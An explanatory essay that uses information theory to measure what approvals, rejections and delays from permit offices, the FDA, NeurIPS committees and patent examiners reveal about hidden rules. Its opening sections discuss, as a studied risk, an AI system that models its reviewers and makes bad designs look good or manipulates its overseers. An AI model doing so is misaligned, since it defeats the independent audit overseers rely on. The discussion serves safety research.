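# How much approvals, delays and rejections reveal about institutions

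## Replies as a source of knowledge about institutions

Regulators, firms and markets all respond to what others send them. A licensing board approves or refuses an application, a supplier accepts an order at one price and declines it at another, and a planning department leaves a drawing unanswered for six weeks. Each reply or delay depends partly on what was submitted and partly on rules, habits and people that the submitter cannot see. Anyone who keeps a record of the responses can therefore infer something about these hidden causes. Information theory, which Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), provides a unit for measuring how much the responses reveal. An AI system that files designs or places orders can make the same inferences as any other submitter, which is of particular interest when its makers meant it to know nothing about people.

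A system that designs building components, such as stair flights and balcony brackets, might send each design to a city's permit office. Its makers trained it on mechanics, materials and load tests, but not on clerks, councils or building law. The office approves or rejects each design after some days, occasionally with a sentence of explanation. From a hundred replies, the system might learn the office's whole rule, or nothing if its designs were all so cautious that any office would have approved them.

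Here, an *institution* is a regulator, firm or market that answers by rules and people the submitter cannot see, and a *submission* is whatever someone sends it for a decision. The *reply* consists of the *verdict* (accepted or rejected), the time it took, and any text or quantity returned. The *hidden rule* determines which submissions the institution accepts. A *domain-restricted system* is an AI system that its makers intend to know a technical field but to have no models of humans or of itself.

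### The case for systems without human models

Designers may restrict a system to a single field to make it more reliable, without aiming to keep people out. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on narrowly specialised language models, uses the example of structural analysis to argue that a model trained on validated physics simulations gives more reliable and traceable answers than a generalist at comparable cost. It counts the model's inability to answer anything else as a benefit, since the model will less often be confidently wrong about unfamiliar problems.

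In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out at length the AI safety argument for keeping human models out of AI systems. A human model is a system's model of human preferences or of other aspects of human thought and behaviour. One example is a predictor of whether people would approve of a given outcome. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an artificial general intelligence, a system competent across most fields, that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders first run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and review the designs, which come with supporting arguments and metrics. The designs look good, but how much this should reassure the builders depends on what the system knew. If it knew only about transit, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no separate way to make it look good. If it also knew what convinces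 reviewers, it could use that knowledge to make a bad design look good, and where convincing bad designs are easier to produce than good ones, the builders should expect a bad one to get through.

The builders want what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit, which here is the reviewers' judgement. Human modelling makes the audit less independent because it raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and that judgement, which is the amount that one reveals about the other on average. Taken literally, this measure is too coarse. Competent reviewers approve good designs, so outputs and judgement share information even when the system does not model the reviewers at all. The audit is compromised by the mutual information that remains when the quality of the design is held fixed. Garrabrant later said that he intended mutual information only as a pointer to the kind of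 test he had in mind, not as the actual test of whether a system models humans.

Another argument is that if a bug turns a system's behaviour away from what its makers wanted, they are better off if it knows little about human preferences. The worst failures, such as manipulating the overseers or pursuing the reverse of what people value, draw on that knowledge.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models does not make an audit perfectly independent. When builders repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system, they select for outputs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than optimisation inside the system. This is less reassuring when the system receives the rejections directly and revises its own designs, as the permit-office system does, because the auditor's answers then guide its search. They also concede that even seemingly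 independent tasks reveal a little about their human origins. A transit network is for people to ride, so even a bare statement of the problem contains facts about them, and an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever wrote it.

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that how much a system needs to model humans depends mostly on its task, with physics requiring little human modelling and marketing a great deal. An objection to the whole programme also came up. People who oversee how a system reasons, as well as what it produces, must show it which reasoning they approve of, and their corrections teach the system about them. Shah guessed that such oversight might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, and add perhaps one per cent in a sales system. He still preferred to put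 effort into oversight. Garrabrant answered that poor oversight and manipulation are different kinds of risk, and that the neglected approach deserved some work too.

Feedback on results alone does not always avoid the difficulty. Shah allowed that results can be fairly independent of humans, as the result of a load test is. But people wrote the rule behind a building permit, so the verdict carries information about their choices even if nobody comments on the system's reasoning. That information need not amount to a model of people. A system that has worked out that a permit office requires handrails above a certain height has learnt a constraint, and may use it just as it uses the yield strength of steel.

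### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and learning which of eight equally likely inspectors handled a file gives three.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For an outcome X with probabilities p(x) it is

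H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If an office approves half of all designs, its verdict on each one has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the office approves 90% of them, because an observer who always predicts approval will be right nine times in ten.

*Mutual information* is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from seeing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

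where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after Y. Suppose a requirement has an even chance of being in force, and a clerk who is asked about it answers wrongly 11 per cent of the time. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the answer and 0.5 bits after it, so the answer is worth 0.5 bits.

A channel's *capacity* is the most mutual information it can carry, per use or per unit of time, across all possible probabilities of its inputs. The clerk's answers have a capacity of 0.5 bits each, which they reach when the requirement has a 50% chance of being in force. If that chance were 90%, the clerk would convey only about 0.2 bits per answer at the same error rate.

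### Leaks with and without a sender

Communication engineers care about a channel's capacity because a sender can approach it by choosing the inputs and coding the message. A sender can also do this in secret. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs confidential data through someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program's owner does not receive the data. Even with every file and message blocked, the program could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson named such paths covert channels, "not intended for information transfer at all". Closing them is hard, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may find it easier to limit their capacity.

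A *covert channel* has a sender who uses it on purpose, while a *side channel* reveals information that nobody meant to send. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes a side channel's output as an inevitable, if undesirable, consequence of a design. One of its examples is Secure Shell, a program for working on a distant computer, which transmits each keystroke the moment the user types it. An eavesdropper who cannot read the encrypted packets can still time them, and the gaps between keystrokes depend on which keys the user pressed. Earlier researchers had used such timings to cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about eight bits of information.

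The permit office is in much the same position. It does mean to communicate its decision on the design, but what the decision reveals about the hidden rule is a by-product. Nobody at the office chooses rules or words decisions to help applicants work out the rule efficiently. Capacity is therefore an upper bound on what a reply conveys about the rule, but a poor estimate of the actual amount. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021), which deals with leaks from encryption devices, also uses capacity as an upper bound and points out that the attacker cannot choose the channel's inputs. Here the input is the office's rule, and the office's history determines how likely each possible rule is. Replies like the clerk's, which conveyed 0.2 bits out of a possible 0.5, are ordinary.

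The ceiling applies to the average number of bits leaked, and leaks with similar averages can carry very different risks. Issa and colleagues repeat an example that is easiest to see with an 80-bit secret. One leak reveals the entire secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the same 11 bits. Their mutual information is nearly equal, at 10.2 and 11 bits, but an attacker's chance of guessing the secret is at least one in eight under the first leak and one in 2⁶⁹ under the second.

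For this reason they prefer a measure called maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can improve a guess about anything connected with the secret. Maximal leakage can exceed capacity. If an office answers half of all enquiries truthfully and ignores the rest, the capacity is 0.5 bits per enquiry, but the chance of guessing correctly whether a fifty-fifty requirement is in force rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The two differ because capacity counts only what a receiver can recover reliably, while less reliable information can still improve a guess. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, found such gaps in practice when measuring what a computer's decryption times reveal. An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question scores 1 bit on all of these measures, and pure noise scores 0.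 Mutual information remains the right measure of how much a system learns on average, but it can mislead about how likely the system is to guess the whole rule by luck.

### A model of rule, submission and reply

Write R for the hidden rule, x for the submission that the system chooses, and Y for the reply, with its verdict, delay and text. Before the first reply the system has some prior knowledge, which the model expresses as a probability for each rule the institution might have. The model also needs, for every rule and every submission, the probability of each possible reply; clerical error and the season's backlog enter here. With h for all earlier submissions and their replies, the information gained from the next reply is

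I(R;Y|x,h) = H(R|h) − H(R|Y,x,h),

the uncertainty about the rule before the reply, less the average uncertainty after it.

Statisticians use the same model to plan experiments. In the review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* by Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), an experimenter chooses a design, observes an outcome and learns about an unknown quantity. The mutual information between the outcome and the unknown is called expected information gain. The outcome includes anything recorded that the experimenter did not control, which is why delay and wording belong in Y along with the verdict. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) applies the step-by-step version to sequences of experiments and credits the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, in 1956. Security researchers arrived at an equivalent model. In *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and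 adaptive adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) describe an attacker who questions a mechanism that holds a secret, chooses each question based on earlier answers, and may get noisy answers.

A reply therefore cannot convey more information than its own entropy, so a verdict that the system could have predicted with certainty provides none. Rainforth and colleagues note that the gains from successive replies add up to the total gain, provided the system revises all its relevant beliefs at each step. That total cannot exceed H(R), the system's initial uncertainty, however long the correspondence lasts.

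The model assumes favorable conditions for the system in some respects. Boreale and Pampaloni assume that the attacker knows how likely each possible secret is and how the mechanism responds to every question, and that earlier questions don't affect later responses. Permit offices, however, remember applicants and change their rules. A domain-restricted system may also not know how a verdict is reached, and may attribute a rejection to some flaw in its mechanics. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the assumed model fits the process that generates the data. I(R;Y|x,h) is therefore the information that an ideal reasoner with the right probabilities would gain on average. Experiments are needed to measure how much an actual system learns from the same replies.

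### A permit office with twenty possible requirements

Suppose the permit office has a list of 20 possible requirements, such as a minimum tread depth, a fire rating and a maximum gap between balusters. Each is independently in force or not with equal odds. The hidden rule is the set of requirements in force. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sets, so identifying the rule takes 20 bits of information. Equal odds describe a system with no information about what permit offices usually require. If it had information that put the probability of each requirement being in force at nine in ten, only 9.4 bits would be left to learn.

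A design meets some of the 20 requirements and fails others, and it passes if it meets every one that is in force. In the simplest version, the clerks make no mistakes and the reply contains only the verdict.

A hundred verdicts can carry at most 100 bits, five times the 20 bits needed to specify the rule, so the number of replies alone does not stop the system from learning the whole rule. How many submissions that takes depends on which designs the system sends. A design that fails exactly two requirements passes only if neither is in force, which has a probability of 1/4. That verdict has an entropy of 0.81 bits, all of it information about the rule because the clerks make no mistakes. A design that meets all 20 requirements passes under every one of the million-odd possible rules, so its approval gives 0 bits. In the model of Boreale and Pampaloni, the most that any series of questions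 can reveal depends only on which secrets the answers can tell apart. So if every design the system can produce has deep enough treads, no number of verdicts will show whether the office has a tread requirement.

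## What an approval or a rejection can tell

A design that fails exactly two of the permit office's possible requirements yields 0.81 bits on average, but an approval gives more information than a rejection. Approval shows that neither requirement is in force, which leaves a quarter of the possible rules (262,144 of 1,048,576) and gives the applicant 2 bits. Rejection shows only that at least one of the two is in force, so three quarters of the rules remain and the applicant gains 0.42 bits.

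### Surprise and entropy

The *surprise* of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. An applicant who gives a submission a probability p of approval therefore gets −log₂ p bits of surprise from an approval and −log₂(1 − p) from a rejection. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the entropy of the verdict Y:

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance of approval | Surprise of approval (bits) | Surprise of rejection (bits) | Entropy of the verdict (bits) |
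|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

A rejection that had a 1% chance of happening is very informative but rare. When approval is 99% likely, a hundred verdicts carry at most about 8 bits of information in total, compared with 100 bits when approval is 50% likely. A yes-or-no verdict can carry at most 1 bit on average, and the same limit applies to the pass-or-fail rewards that developers use to train AI systems.

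An applicant who wants to learn the approval rule should submit designs with an even chance of passing, and about half will be rejected. One who just wants permits should submit designs that are almost sure to pass, but will learn the rule slowly.

### The applicant's own forecast

The p in the formula is the probability of approval that the applicant gave this submission, based on everything the applicant knew beforehand. The institution's average approval rate can be a poor substitute. Suppose an office approves 95% of designs. A newcomer who knows only this figure faces 0.29 bits of uncertainty, but if an applicant submits an unusual cantilevered stair and rates its chances as even, the verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. Conversely, in an office that approves half of all designs, a builder whose standard stair flights pass 99 times in 100 learns at most 0.08 bits from each verdict.

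The overall approval rate limits how much the average verdict can reveal. If forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that designs with a forecast of 70% pass 70% of the time, the mean entropy across all submissions cannot exceed the entropy at the overall approval rate, because the entropy curve bends downwards. For example, if half the submissions are sure to pass and the other half are sure to fail, the overall rate is 50% but no single verdict is uncertain.

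Real forecasts can be far from calibrated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The median author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, but the true rate was 25.8%. An author who gave 70% to a paper with the average chance would face an expected surprise of 1.42 bits, compared with 0.82 bits for an author who knew the true rate. The extra 0.6 bits measure the error in the forecast, but they don't show whether the author misjudged the paper or the conference. A domain-restricted system that doesn't know how an office works would face the same ambiguity after a run of unexpected rejections.

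### Rule and noise

A verdict can be hard to predict and still give no information about a rule. If an office approved a quarter of all designs by lottery, each verdict would have an entropy of 0.81 bits, the same as for the design that fails two requirements. Someone who saw a thousand of these verdicts could estimate the odds of approval but would learn nothing about the requirements for treads or handrails.

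To separate the two cases, start from the joint uncertainty about the hidden rule R and the verdict Y on a submission x. It equals the uncertainty about either one, plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains once the first is known. Both orders give the same total:

H(R) + H(Y|x,R) = H(Y|x) + H(R|Y,x).

All four terms take earlier replies as already known. The applicant's choice of x does not change H(R), because the applicant makes that choice from what it already knows. Moving one term to each side gives

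H(R) − H(R|Y,x) = H(Y|x) − H(Y|x,R).

The left side is the drop in uncertainty about the rule, which is the mutual information I(R;Y|x). Hence

H(Y|x) = I(R;Y|x) + H(Y|x,R).

The applicant's uncertainty about the verdict therefore has two parts. The first, I(R;Y|x), is how much the applicant learns about the rule from the verdict, on average. The second, H(Y|x,R), is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the rule, and it comes from noise such as clerical errors, a reviewer's mood or a lost page. This noise is zero for the office that applies its requirements without error and the whole 0.81 bits for the office that draws lots.

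Now suppose the permit office applies its rule correctly, but a clerk records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. Noise then accounts for 0.47 bits per verdict, so each verdict can carry at most 0.53 bits of information about the rule. It carries that much only when the rule has an even chance of favouring the design.

Random error removes a larger share of the information when one outcome is much more likely than the other, as it did with the clerk who answered enquiries. For a design with a 99% chance of approval under the rule, error reduces the information in the decision from 0.08 to 0.02 bits. A rejection would convey 6.64 bits in an error-free office, but here nearly 11% of such designs are rejected, and eleven in twelve of those rejections are due to clerical error.

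### Drug approvals in the United States

Published approval counts give an upper limit on the entropy of the average verdict, provided that they describe the submissions in question. In 2025, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which reviews most medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved 46 novel drugs and issued 19 rejection letters, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Approvals made up 71% of these 65 verdicts, which gives an entropy of 0.87 bits. This is the most that an outsider who knew only this rate could learn from the average verdict, leaving aside any reasons in the letter.

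The 71% correctly describes the year's verdicts, but it is not the probability that a newly filed application will succeed. The 65 verdicts do not follow one group of applications from filing to decision. Seven of the 46 approved drugs had needed more than one round of review, so their first rejections may fall in earlier years. The 19 letters concerned 18 drugs, some of which may win approval later. Neither count includes applications that companies withdrew or that were still pending at the end of December.

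The FDA also reports that 39 of the 46 drugs, or 85%, gained approval in their first round of review. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, quotes an FDA official who described this as higher than in recent years. The figure covers only drugs that the centre eventually approved, so it doesn't measure how often first applications succeed. If an agency approved ten of a hundred first applications and the other ninety applicants never reapplied, it would report 100% on this measure.

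A company that forecast an 85% chance of approval would calculate the entropy of its first verdict as 0.61 bits, which is probably too low. If all 18 drugs that received rejection letters in 2025 were on their first attempt, 39 of 57 first verdicts were approvals, or 68%, which gives an entropy of 0.90 bits.

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year groups applications by the year the agency received them, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. For applications from fiscal year 2024, the preliminary first-round approval rates were 76% for drugs on the faster priority track and 68% for standard ones. These rates cover all new drug and biologic applications in the user-fee programme, including those for products that are not novel. One passage describes the priority figure as a share of *approved* applications, which would give it the same flaw as the 85%, but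 the executive summary describes both figures as shares of applications filed. Across ten years of applications, the rate ranged from 50% for standard applications in 2020 (an entropy of 1 bit) to 89% for priority ones in 2018 (0.5 bits).

A company knows much more about its own drug than these averages show. It has the trial results, and it has often discussed the design of the trials with the agency, whose drug centre received over 4,500 meeting requests in 2025. The FDA attributes the high share of first-round approvals partly to the guidance its staff give developers. A company that has received such guidance already knows some of what it would otherwise have learned from the decision.

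Canada is a more extreme case. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, the national regulator approved 257 of the 272 new active substances it considered from December 2015 to the end of 2022. If the other 15 are counted as rejections, the outcome has an entropy of 0.31 bits. But in 11 of those 15 cases, the company withdrew after the regulator pointed out deficiencies in the data, so it knew the regulator's view before any formal decision.

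### Two committees for the same paper

An approval rate limits how much decisions can vary, whether because of the institution's rule or because of noise, but it doesn't show how much of the variation is noise. To measure that, an institution must have two groups judge the same submissions, with neither group aware of the other. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they had run as the conference's programme chairs. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees, split the senior reviewers by hand so that both committees covered the same fields, and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%), of which one committee accepted 21 and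 the other accepted 22. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment seven years later, with more than five times as many submissions. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers and drew a separate pair of committees for each one, without telling the committees. Authors received both sets of reviews, with instructions to answer each independently. Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99 and both rejected 462. The first committee alone accepted 107, and the second alone accepted 96. Authors withdrew the remaining 118 after seeing their reviews. Again, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

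The mutual information between the two committees' verdicts on a paper, computed from these counts, is 0.073 bits for 2014. For 2021 it is 0.066 bits without the withdrawn papers, or 0.077 bits if they count as rejections by both committees. A single verdict has an entropy of about 0.8 bits, so learning one committee's decision removes less than a tenth of the uncertainty about the other's.

These figures are a floor on how much one verdict reveals about anything the committees have in common. Let S stand for all of that: the paper itself, the reviewing instructions, the standards of the field. Assume that once S is fixed, the verdicts Y₁ and Y₂ vary independently. Then Y₂ adds nothing about Y₁ that S does not already contain, and

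I(Y₁;S) = I(Y₁;Y₂) + I(Y₁;S|Y₂).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y₁;S) is at least I(Y₁;Y₂).

The true figure may be well above the floor, because comparing two verdicts counts the noise twice. In the permit office with 10% clerical error, one verdict on an evenly balanced design gives 0.53 bits of information about the rule, but two verdicts on that design share only 0.32 bits.

A rough model can estimate the gap for NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in individual reviewers' scores, after correcting for generous and harsh markers, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. The model assumes that the same is true of a whole committee's judgement, that both halves follow normal distributions, and that each committee accepts the top 26% of papers. It reproduces the observed overlap of about one half. Under these assumptions, a verdict carries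 roughly 0.24 bits about a paper's shared quality and about 0.59 bits of noise. The floor of about 0.07 bits requires only that the committees are independent.

That independence was imperfect in 2021. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews that looked more promising, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher score. The acceptance rate per committee was also lower for duplicated papers (22.7%) than for papers outside the experiment (25.8%). The earlier experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept between 38% and just over 60%. Still, the results from the two years agree closely, which is some reassurance that neither is a fluke.

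Most of the noise seems to come from papers near the borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the two committees had disagreed, 48% of the responses were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A stricter threshold did not reduce the noise. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for a talk or a highlighted presentation and agreed on only three. At that level, one committee's verdict gives about 0.003 bits of information about the other's, though this estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three papers.

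S may have little to do with merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting references, without their decisions being correct. A submitter could easily learn such a rule from verdicts. For the papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations. An author who worked out what the committees wanted would have learned something about NeurIPS, but perhaps little about which papers would become influential. S also includes qualities of the paper that its author may already know, so not all of the shared information is new information about the conference.

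### Differences between examiners

Noise in the decomposition is whatever moves the verdict apart from the rule R. If R is the office's common standard, noise includes the luck of who handles the file, and an applicant can learn about that too. Writing E for the person who decides, the noise splits again:

H(Y|x,R) = I(E;Y|x,R) + H(Y|x,R,E).

The first term is the part of the noise that depends on who decides. An applicant who knows who is deciding the case, and how that person tends to decide, can predict this part. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even with that knowledge.

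Patent offices provide the best records of such differences. Economists call an examiner's overall rate of granting patents *leniency* (*Leniency Designs*, 2025). Comparing the leniency of two examiners is fair only if they receive similar applications. Righi and Simcoe describe how the US Patent and Trademark Office sends an application to a group of specialists called an art unit, and then to one examiner in that unit. Several studies have treated the choice of examiner within the unit as more or less random.

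Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,846 US applications filed in January 2001. In interviews, supervisors said they mostly assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. Within art units, examiners with at least eight years' experience granted patents 11 percentage points more often than those with less than two years. The experienced examiners were also more likely to grant a patent without first rejecting the application. Lemley and Sampat found little sign that these examiners had received better applications.

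An 11-point gap matters a great deal to an inventor but provides little information. The grant rates and application counts of the experience groups imply that knowing an examiner's experience reduces uncertainty about the verdict by only about 0.01 bits, because every group grants most of its applications. Individual examiners can differ far more than experience groups do. Borella (2024) found some whose allowance rates ranged from under 1% to 4%, far below those of their art units. An applicant who knows they have such an examiner can be almost certain of a rejection, and so learns little when it comes.

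Lemley and Sampat also compared US verdicts with those of the European Patent Office on the same inventions. Of 2,140 inventions with a decision from both offices, 1,143 were granted by both and 344 were refused or abandoned at both. The US office alone granted 525, and the European office alone 128. The two offices' verdicts share 0.088 bits of information, slightly more than those of the two NeurIPS committees, even though the offices apply different laws. More experienced US examiners were more likely to grant patents on inventions that the European office had rejected, but experience made no significant difference for those it had granted. So the identity of the examiner seems to matter most in doubtful cases, where verdicts are also hardest to predict.

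Patent applications may not be assigned to examiners entirely at random within art units. Frakes and Wasserman cite evidence that assignment partly follows examiners' narrower specialties, so some of the gap between examiners' grant rates may reflect differences in the applications.

No office has sent one application to its whole staff, so Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026), in *The Patent Lottery*, simulated this with a language model. They defined seven examiner profiles with numerical settings for traits such as strictness and seniority, created two examiners from each, and gave all 14 the same 100 appealed cases. The share of favourable decisions, meaning a grant or an invitation to amend, ran from 7% for the strictest profile to 99.5% for the most lenient. Based on the rates for all seven profiles, knowing the profile gives about 0.30 bits of information per verdict, some thirty times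 as much as knowing a real examiner's experience. That comparison is weak evidence about real offices, because Jang and colleagues chose extreme profiles and instructed strict examiners to resolve doubts towards rejection, so the direction of this effect was built in. They did not specify which way seniority should affect decisions, and the senior profile was still somewhat more lenient, as in Lemley and Sampat's records.

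A domain-restricted system could pick up such differences without any concept of an examiner. If an office assigned files by the last digit of a serial number, as many US supervisors did in 2001, the system might detect that designs with numbers ending in 3 failed unusually often. It would then be using one person's strictness to predict verdicts, but its records would not show whether the pattern came from a person or from the number itself.

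## What a delay can tell

An applicant may learn different things from an approval that arrives after three days and one that arrives after three months. If an office could reply on any of n distinguishable days, the delay can convey at most log₂ n bits. For 300 possible days, that is 8.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the verdict.

This ceiling is crude because it assumes that all 300 days are equally likely and includes every cause of delay, even those that don't interest the applicant. Let D be the delay on a submission x, and let Z be the hidden cause that interests the applicant, such as the office's rule or its backlog. As with a verdict, the average amount the applicant learns about Z is the mutual information, I(Z;D|x), which excludes variation in delay from other causes.

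### Work, backlog and chance

A waiting time can depend on how much work the submission needs, which review track it is on, how busy the office is, whether there is a deadline, and chance events such as a clerk's illness. Of these, the amount of work links the delay most directly to the hidden rule.

A design that meets all 20 of the permit office's possible requirements is certain to be approved, so the approval gives 0 bits. But suppose the clerks spend one day checking each requirement that is in force. The delay in days then equals the number of requirements in force, which gives the applicant 3.2 bits. That is more than three verdicts could convey, at most 1 bit each, though the applicant still doesn't know which requirements are in force.

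A backlog can hide most of this information. If the queue adds a random wait with a standard deviation of five days, the same delay gives only about 0.13 bits. A hundred such delays would give about 2.2 bits if the backlog varied independently each time, but real backlogs last for weeks, so the gain would be smaller.

Researchers who study attacks on websites face the same problem. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the service time, which a request would take on an otherwise idle server, from the response time, which also includes delays caused by other requests. An attacker wants to know the service time but can measure only the response time. In the standard queue model the paper uses, the average response time is the average service time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of the server's capacity in use. A server therefore takes 1.7 times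 as long at 40% load as when idle, and 3.3 times as long at 70% load.

Bozzolan and colleagues tested this on a copy of WordPress, a program for running websites, by timing requests from logged-in and logged-out users. At 40% load, the two kinds of request were easier to tell apart after 100 observations than after 16. At 70% load, their response times still overlapped heavily after 100 observations. The attacker therefore uses requests of known type to estimate the service times and the current load before classifying unknown requests. An applicant could similarly file a standard design at regular intervals and use its delay to estimate the office's backlog.

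### Two review tracks

Suppose an office has a fast track that averages 6 months and a slow track that averages 10. An applicant doesn't know which track a submission is on and considers them equally likely. If delays on each track follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then after a reply at d months the odds that the submission was on the slow track are

P(slow|d) / P(fast|d) = exp(4(d − 8)/s²).

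A reply at 8 months leaves the odds even. If s is 1 month, a reply at 7 months makes the fast track 55 times as likely as the slow one and leaves 0.13 bits of uncertainty. If s is 4 months, the same reply raises the probability of the fast track only to 56% and leaves 0.99 bits.

The mutual information is 1 bit minus the average uncertainty about the track that remains once the delay is known. Calculated numerically, that average is 0.09 bits for the 1-month spread and 0.84 bits for the 4-month spread, so the delay reveals 0.91 bits about the track with the 1-month spread and 0.16 bits with the 4-month spread. The 0.16 figure is approximate, because a normal distribution that wide puts about 7% of fast-track replies before the submission date.

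An applicant who notes only whether the reply came before or after 8 months would learn somewhat less: 0.84 bits with the narrow spread and 0.11 bits with the wide one. Guessing the track from this would be wrong 2% and 31% of the time, respectively.

The averages in this example match the FDA's goals of 6 months for priority drug applications and 10 months for standard ones. A drug company already knows which track its application is on, so it can learn only from how the delay differs from what is normal for that track.

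### Inference from silence

An applicant can learn from a delay before it ends. Suppose the permit office will reject 20% of a certain kind of design. Each month it sends out half of its pending approvals but only a quarter of its pending rejections, perhaps because a rejection needs a second signature. After one month without a reply, a design the office will reject is 1.5 times as likely (0.75/0.5) to be still pending as one it will approve. Each month without a reply therefore multiplies the odds of rejection by 1.5.

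| Months of silence | Odds of rejection | Chance of rejection | Designs still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 46% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% | 11% |
| 6 | 2.85 | 74% | 5% |

An applicant can learn something from silence and still become less certain of the verdict. The verdict's entropy rises from 0.72 bits at the start to 0.85 bits after a silent month, because the chance of rejection is now closer to even. But 45% of applicants have received their verdict by then and have no uncertainty left. Averaged over all applicants, the first month reduces uncertainty about the verdict by 0.26 bits.

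Once the verdict arrives, the delay in this example has nothing to add. For a verdict V and a delay D together, the information about the rule R is

I(R;V,D|x) = I(R;V|x) + I(R;D|V,x).

The last term is zero here because the delay depends only on the verdict. Silence let the applicant predict the verdict early but gave no extra information about the rule. By contrast, the delay at the office that spent a day on each requirement was informative even though the verdict was certain.

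Whether silence suggests approval or rejection depends on the office's habits. If it sent out rejections faster than approvals, with the two monthly rates swapped, six months of silence would reduce the chance of rejection from 20% to 2%. If the whole office stopped work for a month, silence that month would be equally likely for both kinds of design and the odds would not change. An applicant who didn't know about the stoppage would become too pessimistic. Such causes can be hard to rule out. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that a staffing shortage at the agency is affecting drug companies, so a slow reply from an understaffed office may have little to do with the application.

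An AI system also has to register that time is passing, which language models do poorly without help. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models know when earlier information has become too old to rely on. They gave the models conversations with gaps of different lengths and compared the models' decisions about whether to look something up again with human judges' decisions. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50%, as random guessing would, and none scored above 65% even with timestamps. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated under a time limit. Telling them at every turn how much time remained, instead of only the total at the start, changed the outcomes, which suggests that agents told only the total often lost track of time.

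*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to models having no basis for estimating how long tools or people will take to respond, even when they receive timestamps. A log of past submissions with their filing and reply dates would provide that basis. A domain-restricted system could then treat the delay as one more measured quantity, like the load at which a bracket fails. The experiments with conversational agents don't test how well a system would learn from such a log.

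### Deadlines

A deadline pulls replies towards the same date, whatever would otherwise have made their timing differ. Suppose an office with a 300-day limit sends 96% of its replies evenly over the last ten days and the rest evenly over the first 290. The entropy of the delay is then 3.8 bits, compared with 8.2 bits if all the replies were spread evenly over the 300 days.

The FDA sets a goal date for each decision on a new drug. Its drug centre met that date for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025, or 96%, according to the FDA. A company that knew this rate would get 0.06 bits of information from an approval that met its goal date and 4.5 bits from one that missed it. On average, learning whether the agency met the date gives 0.26 bits. The exact day may give more information, since some approvals that met the goal date came well before it.

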